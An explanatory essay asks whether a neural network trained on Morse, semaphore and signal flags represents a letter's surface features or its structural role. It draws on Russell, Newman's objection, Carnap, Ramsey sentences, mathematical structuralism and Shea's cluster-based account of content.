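# Surface features or structural roles: how neural networks represent the same symbol across different codes

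## One letter in several codes

A neural network that learns to recognise a symbol in several forms can rely on properties of the signal, such as its duration, its colours or the angle at which a person holds a flag. It can also rely on the symbol's place among the other symbols, as when K comes after J and before L. Philosophers, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have all studied how to tell which kind of property a system represents. This is difficult because a network can answer every test correctly without the results showing which kind it represents.

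Signalling codes are a convenient example because they give one letter several forms with almost nothing physical in common. Nobody appears to have published a study of one network trained on Morse, semaphore and signal flags together, so the three codes are used here as an illustration, and the evidence has to come from the most similar existing experiments.

### The letter K

A code is any system that gives each letter a signal form. Print is a code in this sense, and so is Braille.

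In Morse code the letter K is a dash, a dot and a dash. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *International Code of Signals* (2020), the handbook that ships use for signalling, specifies that a dash lasts as long as three dots and that a silence of one dot separates the elements of a letter. K therefore takes nine dot-lengths. In semaphore a person holds two flags, each of which can point in one of eight directions. For K, according to Croft's *Semaphore Flag Signalling System*, the left hand points straight up and the right hand points down and outward at 45 degrees. Blue Water Sailing's *Communications for Cruisers* (2010) describes the signal flag for K as a rectangle with a yellow left half and a blue right half.

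Someone who knows all three codes writes down the same letter each time. Sailors also give a lone K the same meaning however it is sent, which is "I wish to communicate with you" in the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's list.

Changing the code is different from changing the sense that receives it. NATO's *Phonetic alphabet, codes & signals* (2018) describes Morse as on-off tones, light flashes or clicks, so one code can reach either the ear or the eye, while semaphore and signal flags are two codes that both reach the eye. Researchers use the word "cross-modal" for comparisons between senses or, in a network, between kinds of input such as sound and images. A network that links a K in tones to a K in light flashes has made a cross-modal link, but an easy one, because both signals have the same long-short-long rhythm. The signal flag for K, a yellow and blue rectangle, has no such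 feature in common with the Morse letter.

### What a network does with a signal

The input to a network is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a flag or the loudness of a recording at each moment. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums. In symbols, a layer turns an input *x* into *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* hold the weights and *h* is the layer's activation vector for that input. A vector of 500 numbers is a point in a 500-dimensional space, where distance is defined the same way as on a sheet of paper. The last layer produces one score for each letter, and the letter with the highest score is the network's answer.

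Training sets the weights. The procedure feeds the network a labeled example, such as a recording labeled "K", measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

Two photographs of the same flag never match exactly, so their activation vectors differ a little. The vectors for one flag form a cluster when they lie close together and well away from the vectors for other flags. An activation vector is invariant to a change in the input if the vector stays the same when that change is made. A network that reads flags well is somewhat invariant to wind and light, and one that reads Morse well is somewhat invariant to the sender's speed. Invariance to the code itself would be much more surprising, because the network would have to produce the same vector for K from a rhythm and from a coloured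 rectangle.

### Separate clusters, shared clusters, shared structure

A surface feature is a property of a signal's form, such as the number of dots, the angle of an arm or a colour. A role is an item's place in a set of relations, whatever form the item takes. K's role in alphabetical order is to come between J and L. It has other roles in other relations, such as being one of the rarer letters of English and often following C in English words. A structure is a pattern of relations considered apart from the items related. Twenty-six houses in a row have the same structure as the alphabet with respect to order. Replacing Morse code with flags changes every surface feature of the letters but not their alphabetical order.

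In Morse, the letters J, K, L and M are dot-dash-dash-dash, dash-dot-dash, dot-dash-dot-dot and dash-dash. As flags, J is blue with a white band across the middle, K is the yellow and blue rectangle, L has yellow and black quarters, and M is blue with a white diagonal cross. Suppose an experimenter shows a trained network many examples of all eight signals and plots the activation vectors from one of its layers.

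With **separate clusters**, the plot has eight groups of points. The Morse K's form one group and the flag K's another, and these two groups are no more closely related than the Morse K's and the flag M's, except that they lead to the same output.

With **shared clusters**, the plot has four groups, each with Morse and flag examples mixed together. The arrangement of the groups carries no information about roles. In the purest case, all four are equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so J is as close to M as to K.

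With **shared structure**, the plot again has four mixed groups, but they lie in a row in the order J, K, L, M. A step of the same length and direction leads from each group to the next, and later layers apply that step when the task requires the next letter. If no later part of the network used this arrangement, the network would not have shared structure in this sense.

In idealised form, with the distance from J to K as the unit, the distances come out as follows.

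| Possibility | J to K, both in Morse | J to M, both in Morse | K in Morse to K as a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared clusters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared structure | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Real networks will be messier than this. For example, a network may keep the codes in separate clusters but arrange the letters in the same order within each, as two parallel rows with Morse above and flags below. The clusters still count as separate because neither contains both codes, even though their arrangements match. The answer can also differ between layers. The first layers of almost any network will respond quite differently to tones and pixels, and groups that start out separate may merge in later layers.

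### Why correct answers leave the question open

A layer might have one number that is 1 for a Morse K and 0 for everything else, and a second number that is 1 for a flag K and 0 for everything else. On those two numbers, the Morse K has the activation vector (1, 0) and the flag K has (0, 1). The output layer adds the two numbers to get its score for K, which is 1 for either signal. A different network might have a single number that is 1 for either signal, and its score for K would be the same. The two networks give identical answers to every input, so an experimenter can't use accuracy to determine which one has separate clusters and which has a shared one.

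The same holds for less tidy networks. In a standard output layer, the score for K is *w*·*h* + *b*, a weighted sum of the activation vector plus a constant, and the network answers K wherever this score is higher than the scores of the other 25 letters. Those 25 conditions define a convex region with flat sides, so every point on a straight line between two points in the region also gets the answer K. To be labeled correctly, the Morse K's and the flag K's only need to fall inside this region, which can be very large, with the two groups at opposite ends. Training may well pull them together in the layers near the output, but correct answers don't require it.

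Accuracy also fails to distinguish shared clusters from shared structure, and there is a further reason to doubt that a network that only names isolated symbols would develop shared structure. The usual measure of error for such a network is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the right letter. If the right letter is K, probability wrongly given to its neighbour L adds as much error as the same probability given to Z. If the labels K and Z were exchanged throughout the training set, the network could match its old performance by exchanging the output weights for the two letters and leaving every earlier layer unchanged. The same is true of any reshuffling of the 26 labels. Training on the labels therefore doesn't push the earlier layers towards alphabetical order more than any other order. If those layers do show alphabetical order, it must come from the look or sound of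 the signals, how often each letter appeared in training, or earlier training on another task.

Other tasks do give a network a reason to learn roles. One is counting along the alphabet, where the input is a K and the number 3 and the right answer is N. Swapping the labels K and Z would change the answers, so this task depends on alphabetical order. Predicting the next letter in running text depends on different roles. In English, K is followed by E much more often than by L, and a network could become very good at this task without representing alphabetical order at all. Spelling a word from its sound or from a picture depends on yet another relation, the position of letters within words. Asking whether a network has learned "the role" of K therefore makes little sense without specifying the relation.

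A network that has a reason to learn roles may still not learn them. Counting along the alphabet, with Z leading back to A, involves 26 letters and 25 possible steps, which makes 650 questions per code. A network of moderate size could memorise 650 answers for Morse and another 650 for flags. To rule this out, an experimenter has to keep some questions out of training, for instance by teaching a step of three only in Morse and then testing it in flags.

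### Where surface features and roles already overlap

All this would be simpler if surface features and roles were independent of each other. In real codes they often are not.

Morse is the best-known code in which common letters have short signals. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Huffman Codes for Source Coding* attributes this to the code's design, which used a count of printers' type to identify the common letters. Stony Brook University's *The Mathematics of Communication* reproduces a table of letter frequencies in which E makes up 12.7% of English text and T 9.1%. Their Morse signals are a single dot and a single dash. K, at 0.8%, has three elements, and Q, at 0.1%, has four. If a dot counts as 1 and a dash as 3, with silences left out, the 13 most common letters in the table have an average signal length of 4.5, and the 13 rarest have an average of 7.6.

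Morse code only roughly matches shorter signals to more common letters. Cook (2017), in *How efficient is Morse code*, weighted each letter's signal length by its frequency in a large English corpus and got an average of 4.53. Giving the shortest signals strictly to the most common letters would have reduced this to 4.13. Cook singles out O, a common letter with three dashes, as a clearly poor choice. If frequency had played no part in the assignment, one would expect an average near 6.1, the unweighted mean of the 26 lengths, so the code achieves most of the reduction possible with these signals. A network that sorted Morse signals only by duration would therefore also put the letters roughly in order of frequency.

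Semaphore has a different kind of regularity, which beginners learn in circles. For A to G, one flag hangs down while the other moves round the signaller one step at a time. According to old instructions in the collection of Christchurch City Libraries, the second circle runs from H to N without J, and the right hand stays in the position for A while the left hand moves round. In Croft's list, for example, the right hand stays low for K, L, M and N while the left goes from up to high to out to low. Two flags in two different directions out of eight can form 28 pairs, of which semaphore uses 26 for letters and the other two for a numeral sign and an "annul" sign. Going through the pairs systematically gives something very close to the alphabet. Pathfinders Online's *AY Honors/Communications/Semaphore Code* names J, V and Y as the letters that break the pattern.

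Croft's positions show how closely semaphore matches alphabetical order, once I is given its proper place in the circle. The entry for I repeats the angles of K and is evidently a misprint. Two letters count as similar here if moving one flag by one step turns the first into the second, no matter which hand holds it. Of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the alphabet, 16 are similar, compared with only 26 of the other 300 pairs. A network that had learned only arm angles would therefore place K next to L and L next to M, and an experimenter who looked only at semaphore could easily conclude that it had learned alphabetical order.

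Signal flags are a better control, since their colours don't obviously follow alphabetical order and their designs have changed over time. In *Brown's Signalling* (1916), the flag for G is a pendant with yellow next to the mast and blue at the outer end, coloured much like today's K. Today's G has six vertical stripes in yellow and blue.

In semaphore, some arm positions stand for more than one symbol. The position for A, for example, also means 1. My Sailing Course's *Letters Follow (Flag Semaphore)* (2024), an entry in an online sailing glossary, explains that the positions for A to I and K stand for digits after a "numbers follow" sign and for letters again after a "letters follow" sign. Croft gives K as zero. A photograph of a signaller with the left arm up and the right arm low could therefore mean either K or zero. A classifier that receives one photograph at a time cannot tell which,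 because the answer depends on the earlier signs.

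## What it means to know a structure

When an arm position can mean either K or zero, an observer can see the position and also learn from how the signs are related. Bertrand Russell held in the 1920s that people can learn from physics only how the parts of the physical world are related, not what those parts are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied that people would then know almost nothing about the world except how many parts it has. His reply also applies to the claim that a neural network "contains" the structure of the alphabet.

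### Russell on structure

Russell (1927), in *The Analysis of Matter*, defined what it means for two systems to have the same structure. A set *A* with a relation *R* has the same structure as a set *B* with a relation *S* if there is a one-to-one matching *f* between their members such that *x* has *R* to *y* exactly when *f*(*x*) has *S* to *f*(*y*). Mathematicians call such a matching an isomorphism. The members and relations of the two systems don't have to resemble each other. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gave the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If someone draws a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though a line doesn't resemble an acquaintance.

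Some of Russell's own examples are codes. A book in phonetic spelling has the same structure as the sounds of someone reading it aloud, and a gramophone record has the same structure as its music. Two relations with the same structure share all their logical properties, which Russell defined as those one can state without mentioning the particular relation or its terms. The relation "comes before" among letters has 26 terms, a first and a last, and is transitive, so if J comes before K and K before L, J comes before L. The relation "lies west of" has the same properties in the row of 26 houses.

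The step from here to physics depends on the assumption that different experiences must have different causes. If someone hears notes of several pitches, the physical events that cause them must also differ and form a series that corresponds to the series of pitches. The listener can't infer anything more about those events, including whether they resemble the sounds. Russell concluded that people can validly infer only structure from what they perceive. Newman compared this to what a blind man can learn about a picture from someone's description.

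The matching between two systems is often not one-to-one. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he frowns, so several physical events correspond to one experience. Russell called two systems "semi-similar" when the matching is many-to-one in this way. Different experiences must still have different causes. Similarly, if two activation vectors in a network layer differ, the inputs must have differed, but a dash-dot-dash and a yellow and blue flag could in principle produce the same vector.

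Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann (2024), in *Morphisms (Should Be) Everywhere*, argue more generally that a good map can lose detail as long as it preserves the operations that matter. Their condition is *φ*(*a*·*b*) = *φ*(*a*) ⋆ *φ*(*b*), so combining two things and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping each and then combining. Logarithms satisfy it, since log(*xy*) = log *x* + log *y*. A network that counts along the alphabet would satisfy it if moving three letters on and then two more always led to the same activation vector as moving five. The network could still satisfy this condition while ignoring the weather in the photographs and the speed of the Morse.

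In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell used sameness of structure mainly as evidence of a causal connection. *My Philosophical Development* (1959) gives a simple example in which one person reads aloud from a book and another takes dictation. If the handwriting matches the print word for word, it would be absurd to deny that the print, the reader's voice, what the writer heard and the handwriting are causally connected. The inference is good because hundreds of words in a definite order could hardly match by accident, whereas a single K has no order to compare.

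### Carnap's railway map

Rudolf Carnap went further in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928, usually called the *Aufbau*). He wanted to identify individual things by structure alone, and he illustrated this with a railway map of Eurasia with all the names removed. The map may distort distances and directions as long as the connections are right. To identify the stations, a reader can start with the junctions where the most lines meet. If two junctions have the same number of lines, the reader compares their neighbours, and then the neighbours of those. Most stations will end up with a description that fits no other. If two stations still can't be told apart, Carnap would add other relations, such as roads or telephone lines. He thought that two places that remained alike under every relation known to science would be indistinguishable for science, even though a traveller could be in one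 and not the other.

Demopoulos and Friedman (1989), in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, explain why Carnap hoped to define every scientific term using only the vocabulary of logic. Each person's experiences are private, so people can't agree on what a word stands for by comparing experiences, but they can agree on a pattern of relations. "The letter with exactly ten others before it" comes close to such a definition for the letter K, but "before" isn't a word of logic, so Carnap's program required him to eliminate it too.

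### Newman's objection

Newman's argument against Russell has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Two systems have the same structure if some one-to-one matching preserves their relations.
2. On Russell's view, all that people know about the unperceived world is that some relation *R* gives it a certain structure *W*. They know nothing else about *R*.
3. In Russell's own logic, a relation between two things is just a class of pairs. Any class of pairs will do, whether or not the pairs have anything in common.
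4. For any set and any structure *W* that requires that number of members, some class of pairs from the set has the structure *W*.
5. Therefore, to say that the world has the structure *W* is to say only how many members it has.

The fourth premise has a short proof. Let *B* be a set whose relation *S* has the structure *W*, and let *A* be any set with the same number of members. Then there is a one-to-one matching *f* from *A* to *B*. Now define *R* on *A* by the rule that *x* has *R* to *y* exactly when *f*(*x*) has *S* to *f*(*y*). This definition ensures that *f* preserves the relations, so *A* with *R* has the structure *W*. If *A* has more members than *B*, one can leave the extra ones out. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that for infinite sets the result rests on strong assumptions of set theory, and that in the 1920s it was unclear whether these counted as logic. For a finite set,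 one can just list the pairs.

Suppose an experimenter takes 26 activation vectors from some layer of a network, one for each letter, and wants to know whether they have the structure of the alphabet. "Comes before" holds for 325 pairs of letters. Let *R* be the set of corresponding pairs of vectors, from A's with B's to Y's with Z's. Then *R* mirrors the alphabet perfectly, even if the network has never been trained, and the same would be true if the vectors were replaced by 26 pebbles. Another set of pairs mirrors the order of keys on a typewriter, and there is one for each of the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible orders of the letters. "The network contains the structure of the alphabet" is therefore true of any network with 26 different activation vectors, unless the speaker says which relations are admissible.

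### Which relations are admissible

Excluding relations that are only lists of pairs doesn't answer Newman's objection. He called such relations "fictitious" and all others "real", but showed that real relations are also too easy to find. Suppose someone wants a real relation that holds between one object and each of three others, and between no other pairs. They can name the one object with a Roman letter and the three others with Greek letters. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is then a real relation with the right structure, and a similar trick works for any other structure. Newman's opponent would have to say that some real relations are important and others trivial, but Newman could find no standard of importance for relations when people know only which pairs they hold between.

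With activation vectors, the difficulty arises even without tricks, because they are lists of numbers, which already have relations to one another. For example, twenty-six vectors of different lengths form a series from shortest to longest. Landini (2017) notes in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the structure of a finite series depends only on how many members it has. The series of lengths therefore has the same structure as the alphabet, even if the vector for Q is the shortest and the vector for D the next shortest. This isn't what anyone means by learning alphabetical order. Each vector has to be matched in advance with the letter whose signals produced it. It would then be remarkable if the lengths increased from A to Z, since only one of about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders does so.

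Fixing the matching is still not enough if the experimenter can choose among many relations. Suppose each letter's vector *h* has 500 numbers, and the experimenter looks for weights *u* that make the weighted sum *u*·*h* equal 1 for A, 2 for B and so on up to 26 for Z. This gives 26 linear equations in 500 unknowns. They have a solution whenever none of the 26 vectors is a weighted sum of the others, which is true of almost any vectors picked at random. In that case, suitable weights also exist for every other order of the letters. A decoder with too much freedom can therefore find alphabetical order in a network that has never learned it.

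If the vectors have only two numbers each, the weights amount to a direction in a plane, and the order of the sums changes only when that direction turns past the perpendicular to a line joining two of the points. There are 325 pairs of points, and a full turn passes each pair's perpendicular twice, so at most 650 orders are possible. The chance that random points would allow alphabetical order is less than 2 in 10²⁴. An experimenter who found alphabetical order would therefore learn something about the network, even though the relation is the same kind as before.

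Newman argued that "there is a relation with the structure *W*" has content only if we restrict the relations to a class in which logic alone doesn't guarantee that some member has that structure. He added that we also need evidence that some structures are absent. For a network, that means checking whether the same method would also have found the order of the typewriter keys.

### Natural relations

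One way to choose the class is to say that some relations are more natural than others. Carnap had already arrived at this idea in the *Aufbau*, as Demopoulos and Friedman recount. After defining everything else from one basic relation, a remembered similarity between experiences, he wanted to define that relation by its structure too. He saw that shuffling the basic elements would yield other relations with the same structure, so he restricted the definition to "founded" relations, roughly those that correspond to something people can experience. He suggested counting "founded" as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman call this absurd, which seems right, since nothing about logic explains why similarity between experiences should qualify when an arbitrary list of pairs does not.

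In papers from 1983 and 1984, David Lewis defended natural properties without claiming that they belong to logic. On his view, some properties and relations mark genuine similarities among things, and a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits how people use it. MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, argues that Carnap's founded relations anticipate this view, and reports that Lewis counted "the metaphysician Carnap" among his ancestors. If *R* has to be natural, Newman's conclusion no longer follows from his fourth premise, since no theorem guarantees a natural relation with a given structure. Newman would have said that this makes importance a basic ingredient of the world. Lewis accepted that consequence because he thought similarity and laws of nature require natural properties anyway.

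To use this reply, an experimenter would need to list the natural relations between activation vectors before looking at the results. Distance is the obvious candidate, but distances can change while the network's answers stay the same. Many networks use a function *f* that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, multiplying by ten the weights and the constant that produce one number of the vector, and dividing by ten the weights that the next layer applies to that number, leaves every answer the same. But it changes the distances between letters, and K may get a different nearest neighbour. Lewis could point to physics for his natural relations. For a layer of a network, it is hard to see what would make one measure of distance more natural than another, except how later layers use that layer's output.

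### Causal and observable relations

Newman suggested admitting that people directly know at least one relation between unperceived events, which he called causal proximity. Finding the structure of events under that relation would then be a real discovery. But Russell's strict division would no longer hold. If people can know one such relation directly, they may know others, and Newman thought idealists would be quick to ask why they could not.

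Russell answered Newman by letter on 24 April 1928. He accepted that his claims were "either false or trivial" and wrote that he hadn't meant that people know nothing but structure. He had always assumed that the events people perceive can overlap in space and time with events they don't perceive, and that people can perceive this relation. Demopoulos and Friedman take this as a concession and complain that Russell never explained how such knowledge fits the rest of his theory. Landini disagrees, and thinks Russell took Newman to be making a narrower point about finite series, to which Russell had a full answer. This reading depends partly on a "not" that Landini believes is missing from the letter, or at least implied. The typed original, which Russell corrected by hand, has no sign of one, and the plainer reading is that he conceded Newman's point.

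Unlike Russell, an experimenter studying a neural network can identify a specific relation rather than say only that some relation exists, because every activation vector and weight is available. For instance, a particular weighted sum in the third layer might be smaller for J than for K. The experimenter can then test whether this relation has any effect. If the network uses that sum to count along the alphabet, changing the sum from K's value to L's should make the network answer as though it had received an L, and changes that leave the sum alone should not have this effect. The original problem returns if the experimenter can match internal states to places in the alphabet by any rule, however complicated, so a causal test must also limit which matching rules are allowed.

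### The Ramsey sentence

Most of the later debate has been about a device of the logician Frank Ramsey. Write a scientific theory as Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ), where the *O*'s are terms for things people can observe and the *T*'s are theoretical terms such as "electron". The Ramsey sentence replaces each theoretical term with a variable and says that something fills the gap:

∃*X*₁ … ∃*X*ₘ Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *X*₁, …, *X*ₘ)

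Demopoulos and Friedman, who revived Newman's objection in the 1980s, argue that Russell's theory amounts to accepting the Ramsey sentence as the full statement of scientific knowledge. By Newman's proof, that sentence is true if the theory is consistent, everything it implies about observations is true, and the world has the right number of things in it. Two theories that agree about all observations would then be equally true, which is close to the view that only observations matter. Russell wrote the book partly to get away from that view.

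Hilary Putnam later gave a similar argument against a kind of realism about truth. He showed how to interpret the theoretical terms of any consistent theory with true observable consequences so that the whole theory comes out true. G. H. Merrill answered in 1980 that an arbitrary set of objects need not be the extension of any physical property. Landini describes the outcome as something of a stalemate, because Putnam already found the notion of a physical property problematic.

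For a network, the *O*'s could be signals and answers and the *T*'s its internal workings. Suppose a network receives a letter and returns the next one, with Z leading back to A. Someone proposes that the network has one internal state for each letter, that a relation *T* links each letter's state to the state of the following letter, and that the network answers by following *T*. The Ramsey sentence is that there is some relation *X* of which all this is true. This is also true of a network that has simply memorised 26 answers, because *X* can be the class that pairs J's state with K's, K's with L's and so on. The Ramsey sentence therefore adds only one fact to the list of correct answers, which is that the network has 26 different states.

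A better theory would specify an operation. For example, adding one particular list of numbers to a letter's internal state might move the answer one letter on, whichever letter it is. Experimenters can check this, and a network that had memorised 26 answers in scattered places would almost certainly fail the test. Demopoulos and Friedman concluded that a good account of theories in physics must treat the structure of the world as something people discover rather than stipulate. The same standard seems right for networks, though it isn't clear that researchers share it. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) judged that three of five machine-learning papers appear to treat structure as a human construct and that none appear to treat it as existing independently in nature. One person's classification of five papers is too little evidence for conclusions about the whole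 field.

### Letters as positions in a pattern

Philosophers of mathematics have a more positive use for structure. In "What Numbers Could Not Be" (1965), Paul Benacerraf imagined two children who learn arithmetic from set theory. One learns that each number is the set containing only the number before it, and the other that each number is the set of all smaller numbers. They agree about every sum, but disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Arithmetic can't settle which child is right, so Benacerraf concluded that numbers aren't sets at all. In his view, being the number 3 just means coming after 2 and before 4 in a series that any suitable objects could make up.

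Michael Resnik and Stewart Shapiro developed this into a general view of mathematics. For Resnik, mathematical objects are positions in patterns and have no features apart from their relations to other positions. Shapiro distinguished two ways of talking about a position, one of which treats it like an office that different people can hold. In his terms, K is an office that a dash-dot-dash holds in Morse and a yellow and blue rectangle holds among the flags, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two really is K.

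Ferdinand de Saussure used letters to illustrate a related idea about language. According to his *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which his colleagues compiled from students' notes, a person can write a *t* in several ways as long as nobody confuses it with an *l* or a *d*. The letter gets its "value" only from its differences from other letters. Being distinct from other letters is a much weaker requirement than having a place in the alphabet. A network with shared clusters, all equally far apart, fully meets the weaker requirement, since every letter is distinct from the rest and recognisable in every code. For words, Saussure had richer relations in mind, such as which words can follow or replace each other. Whether a network has learned a letter's role therefore depends on which of these relations define the role.

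### Structures in which letters can change places

The relation also determines whether a position identifies its occupant. Suppose the only relation between letters of the alphabet is "is next to". A and Z each have one neighbour and every other letter has two. Reversing the alphabet swaps A with Z, B with Y and K with P, but all neighbours remain neighbours. A person who knew only which letters are next to each other therefore couldn't tell A from Z or K from P. "Comes before" removes the ambiguity, because K is the only letter with exactly ten others before it. Any rearrangement that moves a letter changes which letters come before which.

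A symmetry of a structure is an isomorphism from the structure to itself. The more symmetries a structure has, the less we can infer from a letter's position about which letter it is.

| Relation among the 26 letters | Number of symmetries | Letters that could take K's place |
|---|---|---|
| Comes before | 1 | K only |
| Is next to | 2 | K and P |
| Comes right after, with A following Z | 26 | All |
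| Is next to, with A next to Z | 52 | All |
| Is different from | About 4 × 10²⁶ | All |

In a footnote, Newman describes four people acquainted in a ring, so that each knows exactly two of the others. Nothing in this pattern distinguishes one person from another. The same is true of letters when we count along the alphabet with Z leading back to A. The relation "three letters on" is the same all the way round, and only the labels on the inputs and outputs determine which point of the circle is K.

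Symmetric structures are a problem for the view that a mathematical object is nothing more than its position in a structure. John Burgess raised the problem in a 1999 review of Shapiro's book, and Jukka Keränen developed it in 2001. The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*. Exchanging them throughout the complex numbers leaves every sum and product correct, so they have the same relations to everything else. If they were only positions, they should therefore be one number, but they are two. Keränen argued that structuralists must either accept this false identity or explain the difference by something that isn't structural. Some structuralists reply that *i* and −*i* add up to zero, a relation that neither has to itself, and that this is enough to make them two. Others hold that a structure can contain two positions even if no further fact distinguishes them.

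In a network, A and Z are distinct because their activation vectors are different lists of numbers, but an experimenter still has to tell which is which. If the experimenter ignored the labels and knew only which letters are neighbours in a Morse layer and in a flag layer, matching K with P would fit exactly as well as matching K with K. Carnap's advice about the railway stations, to add another relation, applies here. Reversing the alphabet exchanges K and P, but it also exchanges E and V. Since E is far more common than V in English, comparing letter frequencies would show which matching is right.

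## When a network's internal states represent a structure

An experimenter can know which activation vector goes with which letter without knowing whether the vector represents the letter, the letter's place in the alphabet, or nothing at all. Philosophers treat this as a question about a state's content, which is what the state is about and therefore what would make it correct or mistaken. A state with the content "this is a K" is mistaken if the signal was an L. Philosophers have argued about content in neural networks since the early 1990s and disagree about how much of a state's content comes from its relations to other states.

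### Churchland's state spaces

In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) explains what is wrong with a common early view that each number in an activation vector has its own content. On this view, one number might stand for "contains a dash", another for "has some blue in it", and the whole vector for a mixture of these. But the property that best fits a single number is often a long list of alternatives that nobody would recognise as one property, and these properties rarely match between two networks trained on the same task. On this view, even a network with random weights would have contents, because each of its numbers also rises in response to some odd collection of signals.

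The philosopher Paul Churchland changed his view in 1998, after Laakso and Cottrell had found that networks of different sizes arrange the same colours in similar ways. He now held that a point in activation space gets its content from its position relative to the other points that have content, and from its causal links to stable features of the surroundings. The vector for K means K partly because of where it lies among the vectors for J, L and the rest. Churchland also needs the causal links because position alone could not determine whether a vector means K or P.

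Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had been arguing with Churchland since their 1992 book. In their 1999 reply, as Shea reports it, they raised two difficulties. One is explaining what could make the activation spaces of two networks the same space. If each number in a vector is a dimension of meaning, a layer with an extra number has an extra dimension. In their example, "wet and potable" doesn't mean the same as "wet and potable and H₂O". A layer of 501 numbers could then never share a content with a layer of 500, so a method that compares the two could not be measuring content.

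This objection depends on the old view that each number has its own meaning. If someone copied one of the 500 numbers in every vector, so that each vector had 501, the clusters would contain the same signals, so it would be strange to say that every content had changed. Shea similarly replies that networks of different sizes can sort signals into the same groups, and that these groups matter for content.

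The other difficulty is how contents can be similar if they are never identical. If K's content depends on its position among all the other letters, moving Q a little changes what K means, so nothing is likely to mean the same in two networks. Churchland can say that their contents are similar, but Fodor and Lepore answer that similarity of content makes no sense unless there is such a thing as sameness of content. Shea accepts this but denies that it refutes Churchland, because Churchland's view allows identical contents, though they are rare. Two networks with the same design and starting weights, trained on the same examples in the same order, would have identical contents. That possibility makes similarity of content coherent, but it doesn't help experimenters much, because the networks worth comparing are never duplicates and experimenters still have to decide how much similarity is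 enough.

### Clusters as the bearers of content

Shea proposes that content belongs primarily to clusters rather than to single numbers. He wanted a description that doesn't depend on a network's particular weights, so that it can fit different networks. It also had to capture part of how a network works and help explain its success on examples outside the training set.

Clusters matter to how a network works because the next layer responds to nearby vectors in nearly the same way. For two vectors *h* and *h*′, it computes *Wh* + *b* and *Wh*′ + *b*, which differ by *W*(*h* − *h*′). If the vectors are close together, this difference is also small, within a limit set by the weights. Vectors that are far apart get similar responses only if the weights map them close together.

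The weights can do this, however, as in the layer that put a Morse K at (1, 0) and a flag K at (0, 1) and gave both the same score. Shea suggests a refinement that could account for this, drawing the boundaries between clusters where a small step makes a large difference to the next layer. Every point on the line between the two K's also gets that score, so on this measure nothing separates them and they would probably count as one cluster. The refinement also helps when rescaling a network changes its distances without changing its answers. But the same network can then have separate clusters on one measure and shared clusters on another, so experimenters should choose their measure before they count clusters.

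The stronger argument for clusters concerns new examples. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg published NETtalk, a network that turned English spelling into speech sounds. A hidden layer, between input and output, separated vowels from consonants, although the network had outputs only for individual sounds. Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word of a text and found that it had grouped words into nouns and verbs, and nouns into animate and inanimate. Shea argues that when new examples fall into existing clusters and the network then gets them right, this is unlikely to be chance. The new examples must share a property with the old ones that matters for the task, and the network uses the cluster to track it.

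He contrasts this with a well-known story, which the researchers never published, about a network trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network failed on a new batch of photographs. In the first batch, all the photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without were taken in the afternoon, so the network had learned the difference in light.

On Shea's account, a cluster represents the task-relevant property that its members share and that distinguishes them from other clusters. A cluster of Morse K's and flag K's would represent that the signal is a K, since the two kinds of signal have little else in common. If the Morse K's formed their own cluster, it would represent something narrower, such as being a K in Morse. If the network placed a photograph of the L flag among the K's, it would misrepresent the flag as a K. Shea acknowledges that what a cluster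 represents depends on the labels people chose for the outputs.

The account therefore distinguishes separate clusters from shared ones, but it doesn't distinguish sharing clusters from sharing structure. Shea uses distances between points only to decide which ones belong to the same cluster. He writes that how clusters are related to each other "does not form part of their content". The clusters for J, K, L and M have the same four contents whether they lie in a row or at the corners of a tetrahedron. This makes it easy for different networks to share contents, which helps Shea answer Fodor and Lepore. But if a network has learned alphabetical order, that order isn't part of its clusters' content.

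### Relations that do the representing

Other philosophers hold that relations between states also represent something. Their usual example is a map. The dots on a map of Europe stand for cities, and a traveller can tell how far apart two cities are from the distance between their dots. A structural representation is, roughly, a set of states whose relations correspond to relations among the things they stand for, in a system that uses this correspondence. The correspondence is Russell's sameness of structure, with one exception. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga allows several states to stand for one item, as the states for a Morse K and a flag K might.

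In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin identifies at least four meanings of "structural representation". For Robert Cummins in 1996, and later Paweł Gładziejewski, it meant a single internal object whose parts are arranged like the parts of what it represents. Gładziejewski also requires that the system exploit the resemblance, that it can use the object when its target is absent, and that it can detect when the representation is wrong. Another meaning, which Cummins described in 1989 and William Ramsey took up in 2007, is a sequence of computations that mirrors a process in the world. For example, when a shop's computer subtracts sales from stock, its states follow the changing contents of the shop. Similarly, a network whose K state turned into an L state on the instruction "next" would follow the alphabet.

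Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, and Churchland in his later work, instead compare all of a network's possible states with the things it has learned to classify. A row of clusters for J, K, L and M would be a structural representation in this sense. Facchin traces the remaining meaning to his own earlier work, in which a detector that switches on and off mirrors the times when its target comes and goes.

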